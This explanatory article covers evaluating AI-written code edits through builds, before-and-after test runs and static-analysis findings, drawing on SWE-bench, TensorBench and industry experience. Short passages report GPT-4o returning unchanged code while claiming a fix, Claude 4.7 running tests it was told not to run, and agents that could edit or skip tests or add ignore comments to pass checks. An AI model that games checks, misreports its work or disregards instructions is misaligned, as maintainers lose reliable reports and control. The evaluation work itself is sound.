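# Judging AI-written code changes by builds, existing tests and newly introduced quality problems

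## Code edits, builds, tests and static analysis

A code edit, or patch, is a set of changed lines that someone applies to an existing codebase. On most projects, programmers decide whether to accept each other's edits using some mix of automatic checks and human reading. Language models now write many of these edits, often as agents, meaning that the model reads files, changes them and runs commands over many steps. Researchers usually count a patch as correct if it passes the tests. Whether that is reason enough to accept the patch is a separate question, and following one small edit is the easiest way to learn the terms needed to answer it.

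### One edit, from request to merge

Django is a framework for building websites in Python. One of its functions, `authenticate()`, takes a username and a password and looks the user up in the database. Aymeric Augustin, in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported that the function did this even when it had received no username. It searched for a user with an empty name, which Django does not allow, and then ran the password hasher, an expensive piece of code, for nothing. Augustin suggested stopping early:

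```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The base revision of an edit is the state of the code just before it. Most questions about an edit can only be answered by comparing the edited code with the base revision, to see what the edit broke and what new problems it introduced.

The first check is whether the code still builds. A build turns source code into something that runs. Two lines of well-formed Python will not break a build, but a successful build in Python is weaker evidence than it sounds.

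The tests run next. They are small programs that call the code and check the result. A target test fails on the base revision and should pass after the edit. Augustin had noticed the problem while writing tests that count database queries, so an obvious target test calls `authenticate()` without credentials and checks that it makes no queries. This test fails on the old code because that code makes one query.

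Existing tests pass on the base revision and should still pass after the edit. Here they guard against an easy mistake. Some Django sites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and `authenticate()` has a step that fetches this value when the username is empty. The new lines belong just below that step. If they are placed just above it, the target test still passes, but the function rejects every login in which the calling code supplies the address as `email`. That would be a regression, meaning that behaviour that worked on the base revision no longer works after the edit.

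GPT-5.2 wrote that version when it tried to recall this edit from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the attempt, which puts the two lines above the step instead of below it. OpenAI presents it as a model reciting the exact human fix. The attempt nearly matches the fix, but an existing test that logs in by email would distinguish them.

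A static analyser looks for problems in source code without running it; a linter is a simple kind. Each problem it reports is called a finding and has a rule, a location and a message. An introduced finding is one that matches no finding on the base revision. For example, Pylint, a widely used analyser for Python, has a rule against functions that return a value on some paths and nothing on others. `authenticate()` broke that rule before the edit and still does, because it returns a user when the password is right and ends without returning anything when the password is wrong, so the edit did not introduce this finding. Many findings concern code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to understand or change but are not bugs in themselves.

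The last step is review by a maintainer, who decides what goes into the project. Augustin raised one point that no tool would have. Django deliberately runs the slow hasher for unknown usernames so that a stranger cannot work out who has an account by timing the replies, and the edit skips the hasher in some cases. Augustin argued that this is harmless because missing credentials typically mean that the user is logging in by another method, whose timing differs anyway. Somebody has to judge whether that argument is right. Django's notifications show that the ticket moved to "Accepted", Augustin opened a pull request (a proposal to merge an edit), and the ticket closed as fixed once the change was in.

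### What a build can catch

How much a successful build proves depends on the language. In a compiled language such as Go, Rust or Java, the compiler checks the code before any of it runs, so a misspelt function name stops the build even in a branch that rarely runs. These compilers also check types, so they reject a call that passes text where the function needs a number. TypeScript's type checker finds the same sorts of mistake, but by default the compiler still produces JavaScript that will run, so a project has to choose to treat type errors as build failures.

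Python catches far fewer errors before a program runs. The interpreter rejects malformed syntax when it loads a file, but it looks up most names only when it reaches the line that uses them. *An Executable Structural Operational Formal Semantics for Python* (2021), which sets out the language's behaviour as formal rules, shows that reading a local variable before it has a value raises an `UnboundLocalError` during the run. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a real example from SymPy, an algebra library. The file containing the function `kernS` loaded without error, but the function crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. The target test for the fix adds one line, which calls `kernS` on that expression.

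In Python, tests catch some of the errors that a compiler would catch in a compiled language, but only in the lines they run. A linter can catch some of the errors they miss, such as undefined names, without running the code.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known way of scoring model-written edits. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including Django and SymPy, and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the human-written change (the reference patch) and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

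For each task, the model receives the issue text and the code at the base revision, but not the tests. To score its patch, Jimenez and colleagues restore the base revision, install the project, add the tests from the original pull request, apply the patch and run those tests. The task counts as solved only if every target test ("fail-to-pass" in the benchmark) and every listed existing test ("pass-to-pass") passes. The typical task has one target test and 51 existing tests. A test that fails to run counts as a failure. There is no separate build check after applying the patch, so a patch that leaves a file unloadable shows up as a batch of failed tests.

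The two sets catch different mistakes. In one of their experiments, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2, the strongest model in their original comparison, the files that the reference patch had edited. It produced 1,078 patches that applied cleanly, with these results:

| Target tests passed | All existing tests pass | Some existing test fails |
|---|---|---|
| All | 110 | 26 |
| Some | 15 | 20 |
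| None | 471 | 436 |

Only 110 of Claude 2's patches count as solved. Another 26 did what the issue requested but broke something else, an outcome Jimenez and colleagues call "Breaking Resolved". Judged by target tests alone, all 136 would have counted as successes, including the nearly one in five that did damage.

Newer systems still make this mistake. *FC-SWE* (2026) compares two ways of training coding agents and shows the patch each produced for the same Django bug, another `UnboundLocalError`. The code set a flag inside a loop, so the flag had no value if the loop ran zero times. The flag needs a value before the loop and a reset on every pass. One agent moved the line that set the flag to before the loop, which fixed the crash but removed the reset. The other kept that line and added a second one before the loop. Both patches passed the one target test, but the first broke 30 existing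 tests while the second broke none.

The list of existing tests, though, comes only from the test files that the original pull request changed. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a patch can therefore break behaviour tested in another file and still count as solved.

### How it became the usual measure, and where it stands

Earlier benchmarks such as HumanEval mostly set self-contained exercises with answers a few lines long. SWE-bench gives the model a real codebase, averaging 438,000 lines, and a problem reported by a user. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits SWE-bench with making the task concrete and reproducible, and lists its components as real issues, full snapshots of the repository and scoring by execution. Scoring by execution probably did the most to spread the benchmark,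 because running tests needs no human judge and allows a model to solve the problem differently from the person who first solved it. Chen and colleagues' search found 849 studies citing SWE-bench. AI companies adopted it too, and *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) includes it among the benchmarks that "the labs love to list in their model releases".

They mostly quote results on a subset called SWE-bench Verified. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject a correct answer, with three developers reviewing each task. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI and the benchmark's creators drew the subset's 500 tasks from the remainder. Most are small. Brand and Denain report that 39% would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, with an average of five changed lines, and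 another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour. Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from Django.

Scores rose quickly. The best result in the original comparison was 1.96% on the full benchmark. On Vals AI's public leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the subset as of 1 September 2026, solving 485 of 500 tasks (97.00%). The third-placed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 481. Differences of that size are weak evidence of which model is better, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because performance has saturated.

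OpenAI had given up on it earlier, on 23 February 2026, when the best score was around 81%, because of faults in the tasks. Engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably, and OpenAI judged that 59.4% of them had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Some tests were too narrow. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. Other tests were too broad and checked for fixes that the description didn't include.

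The second reason was contamination, meaning that the answers had been in the models' training data. All the tasks come from public repositories. OpenAI probed models from three companies, and each model could reproduce either the reference patch or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. In one case, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

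Together, the two complaints make the 97% look odd. OpenAI's figure implies about 82 faulty tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. Some of those passes may be good guesses, or OpenAI's audit may have been too harsh. Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid, while OpenAI's count implies 16% or more. Memorization is another obvious possible explanation, and it cannot be distinguished from skill by the score alone. Epoch AI, which published the lower estimate, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". OpenAI recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found much less contamination.

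A fresh set of tasks deals with memorised answers but not with what tests leave out, a problem Jimenez and colleagues had already found in 2023. One of their tasks concerned a misleading error message in Requests, a library for fetching web pages. Claude 2 solved it correctly in 6 lines, where the reference patch took 11. But it put the new condition inside a widely used and already fairly intricate part of the code, raising that part's cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through it, from 3 to 5. The reference patch changed a simpler function, whose complexity rose from 2 to 3. On a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude 2's patch also passed its tests, but it added a helper function to convert its input when the code already called a function that would do the conversion if given one more argument.

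These are two hand-picked cases, and neither did much harm. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, Kadam (2026) makes the general point that a program can pass every test and still be hard to read, slow or open to attack. Maintainers do reject patches that pass the tests. The leading models solve nearly every problem in the usual benchmark, so the open question is what an edit must do besides pass the tests to be acceptable.

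## Comparing the code before and after an edit

The least a project can require is that an edit leaves the code no worse than it was on the base revision. A build, a test suite and a static analyser can each check part of that. Together they give a rule that a computer can apply:

```
builds(base)              ⇒  builds(edited)
passing(base)             ⊆  passing(edited)
introduced(base, edited)  ⊆  allowance
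```

If the base revision builds, the edited code must build too. Every test that passed on the base revision must still pass. The edit must introduce no findings except those the project has agreed in advance to tolerate. A project can make each of these requirements a gate, which is a check that blocks any edit that fails it.

The rule only checks whether an edit broke or worsened the code. A patch that changes nothing meets all three conditions, so evaluators still need target tests to check that the edit did what was requested.

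### Why each check needs the base revision

Many real projects have failing tests or analyser findings before an edit, so they could not meet the simpler standard of requiring every test to pass and the analyser to report nothing. Some tests need a database or network connection that the machine lacks, and others describe unfixed bugs. Old findings accumulate in much larger numbers. Li and Yang (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*, followed the reports of two Java analysers, SpotBugs and PMD, through the histories of four open-source projects. In one commit (a saved edit) to JClouds, a toolkit for cloud services, 3,163 SpotBugs findings were present both before and after. If JClouds accepted only code without findings, someone correcting a spelling mistake would first have to clear all of them.

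Comparison protects only what worked on the base revision. If the base revision does not build, none of its tests pass, so any edit satisfies the rule's build and test conditions. A test that already fails cannot reveal new damage either. A project therefore has to repair a broken base revision before the rule is very useful.

Google avoids this comparison for some kinds of finding. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, its engineers fix every existing instance of a problem across the company's code, then turn the check into a compiler error. Any later finding must therefore be newly introduced. Google does this only for checks that never stop the build for correct code and whose findings are easy to fix, which excludes many serious problems.

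### A worked example

In an invented example, the owners of an online shop written in Python ask an agent to let customers pay in euros. On the base revision, 1,190 of the shop's 1,200 tests pass. The ten that fail include the target test for euro payments. The analyser reports 340 findings.

After the edit, the code still builds and the target test passes. But an existing test that checks refunds now fails, because the new code rounds amounts differently. Five of the analyser's 340 old findings are gone, and it reports three new ones.

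| | Base revision | After the edit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code builds | Yes | Yes | No change |
| Passing tests | 1,190 | 1,190 | One gained, one broken |
| Findings | 340 | 338 | Five gone, three introduced |

The edit fails the rule twice, because it broke a test that used to pass and added three problems. The totals don't show either failure, since as many tests pass as before and the analyser reports two fewer problems.

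The five findings that disappeared may not make up for the three new ones, because findings often disappear without being fixed. Of the 1,278 findings in Li and Yang's sample that really did disappear, developers had fixed only 138. The rest disappeared for other reasons, such as somebody deleting the code around them. In the shop, the agent deleted an old function that happened to contain all five. Offsetting would also let an agent make up for a new security hole by removing a few unused imports.

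### Matching findings across the edit

To establish that 335 findings are the same ones as before, a program has to match two lists. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, use a simple procedure, which they applied to about 302,600 AI-written commits:

1. For each source file that the edit changes, take the version from the base revision and the version after the edit.
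2. Run the same analyser on both versions and record the rule, line and message of every finding.
3. Pair findings that have the same rule and message and lie on the same line or a nearby one. These are old findings.
4. Count an unmatched finding in the edited version as introduced if it lies on a line that the edit changed. Count an unmatched finding in the base version as gone.

Both runs have to use the same release of the analyser with the same settings. Otherwise a newly added rule will produce findings that have nothing to do with the edit.

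Here are four of the shop's findings, all from a file called `payments.py`:

| Finding | Line before | Line after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused import `json` | 3 | 3 | Old |
| Handler catches every exception | 88 | 90 | Old |
| Unused variable `fee` | 41 | None | Gone |
| Undefined name `currency` | None | 57 | Introduced |

The warning about the exception handler has the same rule and message as before, and is two lines lower only because the edit added code above it. The warning about the undefined name has no match in the base revision and is on a line that the agent wrote.

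Step 4 also corrects some of the mistakes made in step 3. If an edit adds 200 lines at the top of a file, every old finding below moves by 200 lines, which is too far to count as nearby, so step 3 matches none of them. Step 4 doesn't count them as introduced, because the edit did not change the lines they are on. They still count as gone from the base version, so a count of fixed findings is less trustworthy than a count of introduced ones.

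### Where the matching goes wrong

To measure how often a matcher errs, Li and Yang rebuilt an established one that tries four comparisons in turn. It looks for a finding at the same location, then one at roughly the same distance from the nearest edited block, then one with identical code, and finally one with similar surrounding code. Two researchers checked its labels by hand. Of 1,445 findings that the matcher had labelled as newly introduced, only 999 (69.1%) were new. That share ranged from 31.9% for PMD on Guava, a Java library from Google, to 96.3% for SpotBugs on Spring Boot, a web application framework.

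In one of their examples, a test file has the same warning on lines 201, 203 and 205, and an edit higher up pushes those lines down to 205, 207 and 209. The matcher looks for identical locations first, so it pairs the warning that was on line 205 with the one now on line 205, which came from line 201. The remaining warnings don't match, so the matcher reports two as fixed and two as introduced, although the edit didn't change any of the three lines.

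Li and Yang found 1,174 errors among findings labelled as introduced or removed. Shifted lines of this sort caused 366 of them, and renamed classes, methods and variables caused another 437. Their matcher detects renaming and looks for the best overall set of pairs instead of taking the first match for each finding. It raised the share of correct labels from 64.4% to 90.3%, which still leaves about one label in ten wrong.

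Liu and colleagues' condition about changed lines would also remove the two false reports in that example, since the edit did not change lines 207 and 209. But the condition also hides some real problems. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) mentions a common case from Google in which an edit deletes the code that used a variable, and the analyser then reports the variable as unused on a line the edit did not change.

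An edit can also cause a problem in a file it doesn't change. Suppose the agent renames the shop's `convert()` function but overlooks a call to it in `invoices.py`. Liu and colleagues' procedure analyses only the files that an edit changes, so it would miss the error. In Java or Go the build would fail, but in Python finding the error requires either a test that runs that call or an analysis of the whole project.

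Analysing the whole project takes longer than analysing only an edit. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the company's target for Infer, its analyser for Java, C++ and Objective-C, is an average of 15 to 20 minutes per edit. Infer takes more than an hour on some whole apps, which Facebook considers too slow for code review.

Moved code has the opposite effect and inflates the count. If an edit moves a function to the other end of its file, the comparison tool normally shows deleted lines in one place and added lines in another. The function's old findings then lie on "changed" lines with no matching findings nearby, so they count as introduced. SonarQube, a widely used analysis platform, handles this better. According to SonarSource's *SonarQube analysis process*, it matches two findings if they come from the same rule and their lines contain the same text, wherever in the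 file those lines are. SonarQube still compares one file at a time, though, so if a function moves to a different file, its old findings can count as new.

Matching can also miss a new problem that resembles an old one. If the agent removes a handler that catches every exception and adds a similar one two lines below, the rule, message and approximate line all match, so the new handler is counted as old.

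The analyser would still make mistakes even if the matching were perfect. Liu and colleagues checked 99 introduced findings by hand and judged 85.9% to be real problems. At that rate, and if the mistakes are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the shop's three introduced findings is a false alarm. A gate that rejects every edit with an introduced finding will therefore block some harmless edits.

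An agent can also get rid of a finding without fixing anything. Pylint ignores a rule on any line with a comment that disables it, and most analysers read a settings file that can switch off whole rules. Either change removes the finding from the second list. A project can guard against this by using the base revision's settings for both runs and treating every newly added "ignore" comment as a finding. SonarQube also lets an authorised user mark a finding as accepted or as a false positive without changing the code.

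### Two ways to count regressions

For a single edit, the test line of the rule has a yes-or-no answer. To compare agents over many edits, researchers need a rate, and there are two obvious ones:

- The per-test regression rate is the number of existing tests that the patches broke, divided by the number of existing tests run, with both numbers added up over all patches.
- The per-patch regression rate is the number of patches that broke at least one existing test, divided by the number of patches.

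They can point in opposite directions. Imagine two agents that each write ten patches, with 1,000 existing tests for every patch:

| | Per test | Per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A: one patch breaks 300 tests, nine break none | 300 of 10,000 = 3% | 1 of 10 = 10% |
| Agent B: every patch breaks one test | 10 of 10,000 = 0.1% | 10 of 10 = 100% |

A maintainer could merge nine of agent A's patches and none of agent B's, even though agent B is thirty times better by the per-test rate.

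The per-patch rate is the relevant one for a gate, since one broken test is enough to block an edit. Claude 2 broke at least one existing test in 482 of the 1,078 patches that Jimenez and colleagues scored, a per-patch rate of 45%. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) report both rates but prefer the per-test one because it distinguishes a patch that breaks one test from a patch that breaks a hundred.

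The number of broken tests is only a rough guide to how bad the damage is, because it depends heavily on how many tests happen to run the same code. A misspelt import in a shared file can break hundreds of tests and take a minute to repair. The shop's refund error breaks one test out of 1,190, a per-test rate of 0.08%, and could cost customers money. Readers need both rates, and publishing the number of broken tests for each patch would be better still.

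### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

Both rates rely on a test giving the same result every time. But some tests are flaky, meaning they can both pass and fail on the same version of the code, for instance because they depend on timing. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) reruns tests many times on the same version and counts a test as flaky if it passes at least once and fails at least once.

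A few flaky tests can make many harmless edits look harmful. Suppose five of the shop's 1,190 passing tests each fail in one run out of twenty. If the shop runs its suite once before and once after each edit, more than one in five harmless edits will appear to break something.

The usual remedy for flaky tests is to rerun them. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a system that builds benchmark tasks automatically, runs the tests on the reference patch three times in separate containers and keeps a task only if all the results agree. This catches tests that fail often, but a test that fails in one run out of twenty has an 86% chance of passing all three runs.

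Rerunning a test many times can still miss flakiness. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) describes rerunning 137 tests that an earlier study had labelled as flaky. On different hardware, only 62 both passed and failed, while another 61 passed every time in up to 100 runs. The quantum software study used up to 10,000 runs per test and still does not treat that as a guarantee of finding the rare cases.

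This is likely because the cause of flakiness often lies outside the test. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often lacks enough information to decide whether it is flaky, and that researchers should instead estimate how likely a test is to fail in a given environment. Comparing two versions of the code therefore means running both in the same environment. When an existing test fails after an edit, it makes sense to rerun it on both the base revision and the edited code. If it sometimes fails on the base revision too, the failure is poor evidence against the edit.

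Dismissing failures as flakiness can excuse too much, because an edit can itself make a test flaky, for example by letting two parts of a program write to the same data at once. The test might then pass 100 times out of 100 on the base revision and 97 times out of 100 after the edit. That difference suggests the edit is responsible, but if it had made no difference, all three failures would still fall on the edited side about one time in eight. Someone has to read the code or run the test more times to find out.

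### Edits that change the tests

An agent that can edit the code can usually edit the tests too. It could make the shop's refund test pass by changing the expected amount, or delete the test, or mark it to be skipped. If the project then runs the edited test suite, no existing test fails.

The rule therefore requires running the base revision's copies of the tests against the edited code. Helper files and test settings must also come from the base revision, because changing them can disable tests without changing the tests themselves. A test that no longer runs should count as no longer passing.

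Requiring every previously passing test to still pass is sometimes too strict. If a shop's owners decide that refunds should now exclude the delivery charge, the old refund test should fail, and an edit that keeps it passing is wrong. A benchmark can allow for this by excluding any test that the human-written reference patch also broke. A project still waiting for its first solution has no reference patch, so a person has to approve each changed test, preferably by reviewing it separately from the rest of the edit. New tests written by the agent are welcome, but they can show regressions only if someone also runs them on the base revision for comparison.

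### Showing developers only the new findings

The third line of the rule has a long history in industry, mostly because developers ignored complete lists of warnings. In 2006 Google began running FindBugs, the predecessor of SpotBugs, over its whole codebase every night and put the results on a dashboard. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that few engineers used the dashboard because it was outside their normal work and they found it distracting to separate new findings from old ones. Google set aside a week in May 2009 to work through the warnings, and engineers reviewed 3,954 of them and fixed 640 (16%).

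Google then had FindBugs comment on edits during code review. It was meant to show only new warnings, but it sometimes labelled old ones as new. Google dropped this version in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in a tool that reported so many warnings they did not want to act on. The mislabelling was probably not the main cause, though it likely contributed.

Facebook saw a larger improvement with Infer. At first, Infer ran every night on the whole Android codebase, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the findings to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Those developers fixed almost none. The team then ran Infer on each submitted edit and its base revision, and had it comment on the new findings during review. The share of reported findings that developers fixed rose to over 70%. Facebook had earlier put this share at around 80%, when it released Infer to the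 public.

The analyser and its rate of false alarms were the same, so the change in how Facebook presented the findings must explain most of the difference. This was not a controlled experiment, though. The nightly figure is based on a few dozen findings, and the switch changed several things at once. Developers now received findings while they were still working on the code, and the findings concerned their own edits rather than code a former colleague might have written. Facebook's developers gave both as reasons. The numbers support showing new findings during review, but we can't tell from them how much of the effect comes from the findings being new.

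Tricorder, the system that Google built next, shows most findings only if they are on changed lines. The exceptions include unused variables, for the reason given above, and developers can ask to see the hidden findings. In 2015 Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, most of which never appeared in a review because they were on unchanged lines. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on the findings they see. Sadowski and colleagues report that "Not useful" typically made up about 5% of the clicks counted, and that an analyser goes on probation if its share reaches 10%. By January 2018 there were more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks a day and 250 "Not useful" clicks. The clicks don't measure how often findings are fixed, because some developers fix a problem before a reviewer can click on it, and others ignore a finding without clicking anything.

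SonarQube applies the same idea to pull requests by reporting only findings on code that differs from the target branch, which SonarSource's *Quality standards and new code* calls "new code". Upgrading the analyser therefore does not suddenly block everyone's edits. But if an edit leaves a variable on an untouched line unused, SonarQube does not count that against the edit.

The default gate, described in SonarSource's *Understanding quality gates*, allows no new findings. It also requires tests to run at least 80% of the new code and limits duplication to 3% of the new code, but it skips these two conditions for very small edits. SonarSource's *SonarQube Server 2026.4* describes a second gate, for code written by agents, which is an example of a rule with an allowance. It is stricter about security, reliability and new dependencies, and more permissive about minor maintainability problems.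 These priorities reflect the vendor's own view of where agents go wrong.

### How code can get worse while its tests pass

The build and the analyser are worth running only if they catch harm that the tests miss. This can happen in several ways, and the rule does not cover all of them.

Existing tests can miss a fault, most obviously because no test covers the behaviour. Liu and colleagues found a case in Firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting text from websites. Devin, a coding agent, added a call that passed a variable named `cache`, which did not exist in the method. Any test that reached that call would have crashed. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later. A linter reports an undefined name in seconds, so the third line of the rule, which checks for new quality problems, clearly adds something here.

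Sometimes a suitable test exists but nobody runs it. Large test suites are slow, so developers are tempted to run only the tests near the changed files. As Alonso and colleagues point out, this misses code that depends on those files indirectly. In the shop, the broken refund test might well be in a different folder from the payment tests. SWE-bench's partial list of existing tests has the same weakness. The rule covers every test that passed on the base revision, so a project that runs only some of them is applying a weaker rule.

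Configuration errors are harder to detect because tests usually run with their own settings, such as a small database and a fake payment service. Suppose the agent renames the setting that holds the shop's payment key and updates both the code and the test settings. Every test passes, but the live server still uses the old name, so the shop can't take payments. The build and the analyser are unlikely to detect the error because they don't normally load the live server's settings. A trial run in a copy of the live environment would reveal it.

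Other harm does not show up in the results that tests usually check. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a block that loads data from a file and ignores any error. The block works when the file is good, but if the file is damaged, nobody finds out what went wrong. In another project, GitHub Copilot wrote code that runs a system command with `shell=True`, which hands the command to a program that would also run anything an attacker managed to add to it. The option makes no visible difference on ordinary input. Analysers have rules for both patterns. Developers can write tests for security or speed, but somebody has to think of the danger first, and a test of the requested feature will rarely include it.

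Some quality problems cause trouble only when somebody next edits the code. The redundant conversion function that Claude 2 added to scikit-learn behaves correctly today, but a programmer may later change one of the two conversions without knowing about the other. Analysers measure some of these problems, for example as duplicated code or high complexity, but such findings are difficult to act on. Tricorder leaves out cyclomatic complexity because Google wants every finding to have an obvious fix. Google's review tool would therefore have shown no comment about the complexity that Claude 2's patch added to Requests. A limit on complexity would probably have accepted the patch too, because the result was still not high. It takes many such edits before the code becomes hard to work with, and a rule that compares one edit with its base revision can accept every one of them.

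## Benchmark runs that count build failures and broken tests

Most benchmarks report only the share of tasks solved, so a patch that doesn't compile counts as the same failure as one that compiles but misses the bug. The automatic pipelines that real projects run on each edit are more informative because, as *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026) points out, they check the build settings, the dependencies and the static analyser's output as well as the tests. A few experiments do record failed builds or broken tests separately.

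### Small fixes to C programs in one attempt

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took 212 commits from eight open-source C projects and had language models write them again. The projects range from jansson, a small library for the JSON data format, to FFmpeg, which processes audio and video and has more than a million lines of code. Of the commits, 187 fix bugs and 25 add a small feature. Each changes one function, and the median bug fix is four lines long.

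The models were GPT-4o, Ministral3 (14 billion parameters) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion). Each received the file, the name of the function and the original commit message, and had one attempt. Chong and colleagues put each answer into the project, then ran the Clang static analyser, followed by the project's tests. Two doctoral students read every edit and compared it with the human-written one.

One of the commits adds a function to jansson that returns the number of elements in a JSON object. The last line is where the models went wrong:

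```
return object->hashtable.size;               // jansson's developers
return hashtable_size(&object->hashtable);   // GPT-4o and Ministral3
return object->hashtable.entries;            // Qwen3-Coder
```

None of the three models' versions compiles, because the code has no function called `hashtable_size` and no field called `entries`. Both names are sensible guesses that a programmer would correct after one failed build, but the models could not search the project or run the compiler.

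The exact number of edits that failed to compile is unclear. Chong and colleagues' introduction gives a range of 2 to 32 per model. Their test results, which cover 157 commits, list more: 14 edits by GPT-4o, 40 by Ministral3 and 59 by Qwen3-Coder that did not compile or could not run the tests. Qwen3-Coder's figure is high partly because it returned empty or incomplete code for 44 commits and the laptop that ran it lacked the memory for another 14.

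The analyser looked for problems including memory errors. A null dereference happens when a program follows a pointer that points to nothing, which usually crashes it. An unsafe cast treats a value as a type it may not fit.

| Findings | Human code | GPT-4o | Ministral3 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null dereferences | 23 | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Unsafe casts | 34 | 64 | 72 | 9 |

The comparison is with the human-written edit, not the base revision, so these counts don't show how many findings each edit introduced. The human code has more null dereferences than any model's, so that row is not evidence against the models. The unsafe casts are more worrying, since GPT-4o and Ministral3 have about twice as many as the human code. Qwen3-Coder's low counts are weak evidence of quality, because code it left out can't contain a bad cast. GPT-4o's total of 159 findings, against 61 for the human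 code, exaggerates the difference because 71 of them are undeclared names or syntax errors, which the compiler would have rejected anyway.

Among the edits that could be tested, 86.7% of GPT-4o's passed, as did 78.6% of Qwen3-Coder's and 71.8% of Ministral3's. But the two readers judged only 69 of GPT-4o's 212 edits correct, along with 48 of Qwen3-Coder's and 34 of Ministral3's.

GPT-4o's edits passed the tests on 124 commits, but the readers accepted only 60 of its edits in the projects that have tests. At least 64 of the 124 passing edits, more than half, were therefore wrong. The worst case was FFmpeg, where all 56 of GPT-4o's tested edits passed but the readers accepted only 10 of its 75 edits.

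This happened because many of the original commits had no target test. In one task, GPT-4o had to stop Collections-C, a library of data structures, from comparing a key that might be null. It returned the code unchanged, so no existing test broke, but its response described the problem as fixed. In total, GPT-4o left the code unchanged on 15 commits, Ministral3 on 26 and Qwen3-Coder on 47.

Without target tests, a pass mostly means that the edit broke nothing, and between 13% and 28% of the tested edits failed. When GPT-4o added support for escaped backslashes to packcc, a parser generator, it also deleted three unrelated cases from the same function, and the existing tests caught the deletions.

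The failure rates are out of date. GPT-4o is from 2024, the other two models are small enough to run on a laptop, and none of them could run the code or try again. The gap between passing tests and being correct is less likely to be out of date, because it comes largely from the projects' test suites.

### Regressions in TensorBench

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested stronger models on much larger tasks. All 199 tasks concern Scorch, a framework that extends the machine-learning library PyTorch to handle sparse tensors (arrays of mostly zeros). Scorch translates each operation into C++ and compiles it while the program runs. Many operations share the same translation code, so a small mistake there can break features unrelated to the request.

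This makes Scorch a good place to look for regressions. It has 160 to 280 existing test functions, depending on the base revision. Most of them run an operation on random data and compare the result with a trusted one, usually PyTorch's. A language model wrote nearly all the task descriptions, and Yan and Kjolstad inspected every one. In 194 tasks, the agent has to add a feature, such as a new storage format, and write tests for it. In the other five, it has to reorganise code without changing what the code does.

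The agents had two hours per task and were told they could build the code but not run the test suite. Yan and Kjolstad then applied each patch to a clean copy of the code, rebuilt it and ran the existing tests along with the agent's new ones. A patch passes only if every test passes.

In the table, "Claude" means Anthropic's Claude Opus models running in Claude Code, and "Codex" means OpenAI's GPT-5 models running in its Codex tool. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

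| Agent | Passed | Broke an existing test | Failed only its own new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% | 19.1% |
| Codex 5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% | 17.6% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% | 30.2% |
| Codex 5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% | 24.6% |
| Codex 5.3 | 36.2% | 28.1% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 31.7% | 44.7% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 | 22.1% | 45.2% | 32.7% |

Better agents generally break less, but Codex 5.4 is an exception. It passed five more tasks than Codex 5.3 but also broke existing tests on 17 more. Both numbers could rise because Codex 5.4 had 22 fewer patches that failed to deliver the new feature but broke nothing. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would see a small improvement and miss the additional damaging patches that a maintainer would have to catch.

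It is unclear why Codex 5.4 broke more than Codex 5.3. Its patches were longer, and longer patches are more likely to break shared code. Chance may also have played a part, since each agent attempted each task only once and a difference of 17 tasks out of 199 is not large. The drop from 54 damaging patches with Claude 4.6 to 32 with Claude 4.7 is less likely to be due to chance.

An agent's own tests do not reliably show whether its change broke existing tests. In 19 of Codex 5.5's failures, every test it had written passed but an existing test broke.

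The models were told not to run the test suite, so the figures show how often they break things without that check. An agent that can run the existing tests would presumably repair some of the damage before submitting. But Claude 4.7 ran tests anyway in 33 of its 129 successful attempts. Yan and Kjolstad also start every task from a sound base revision. When an agent builds on its own earlier work, regressions make up nearly half of first failures, according to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026).

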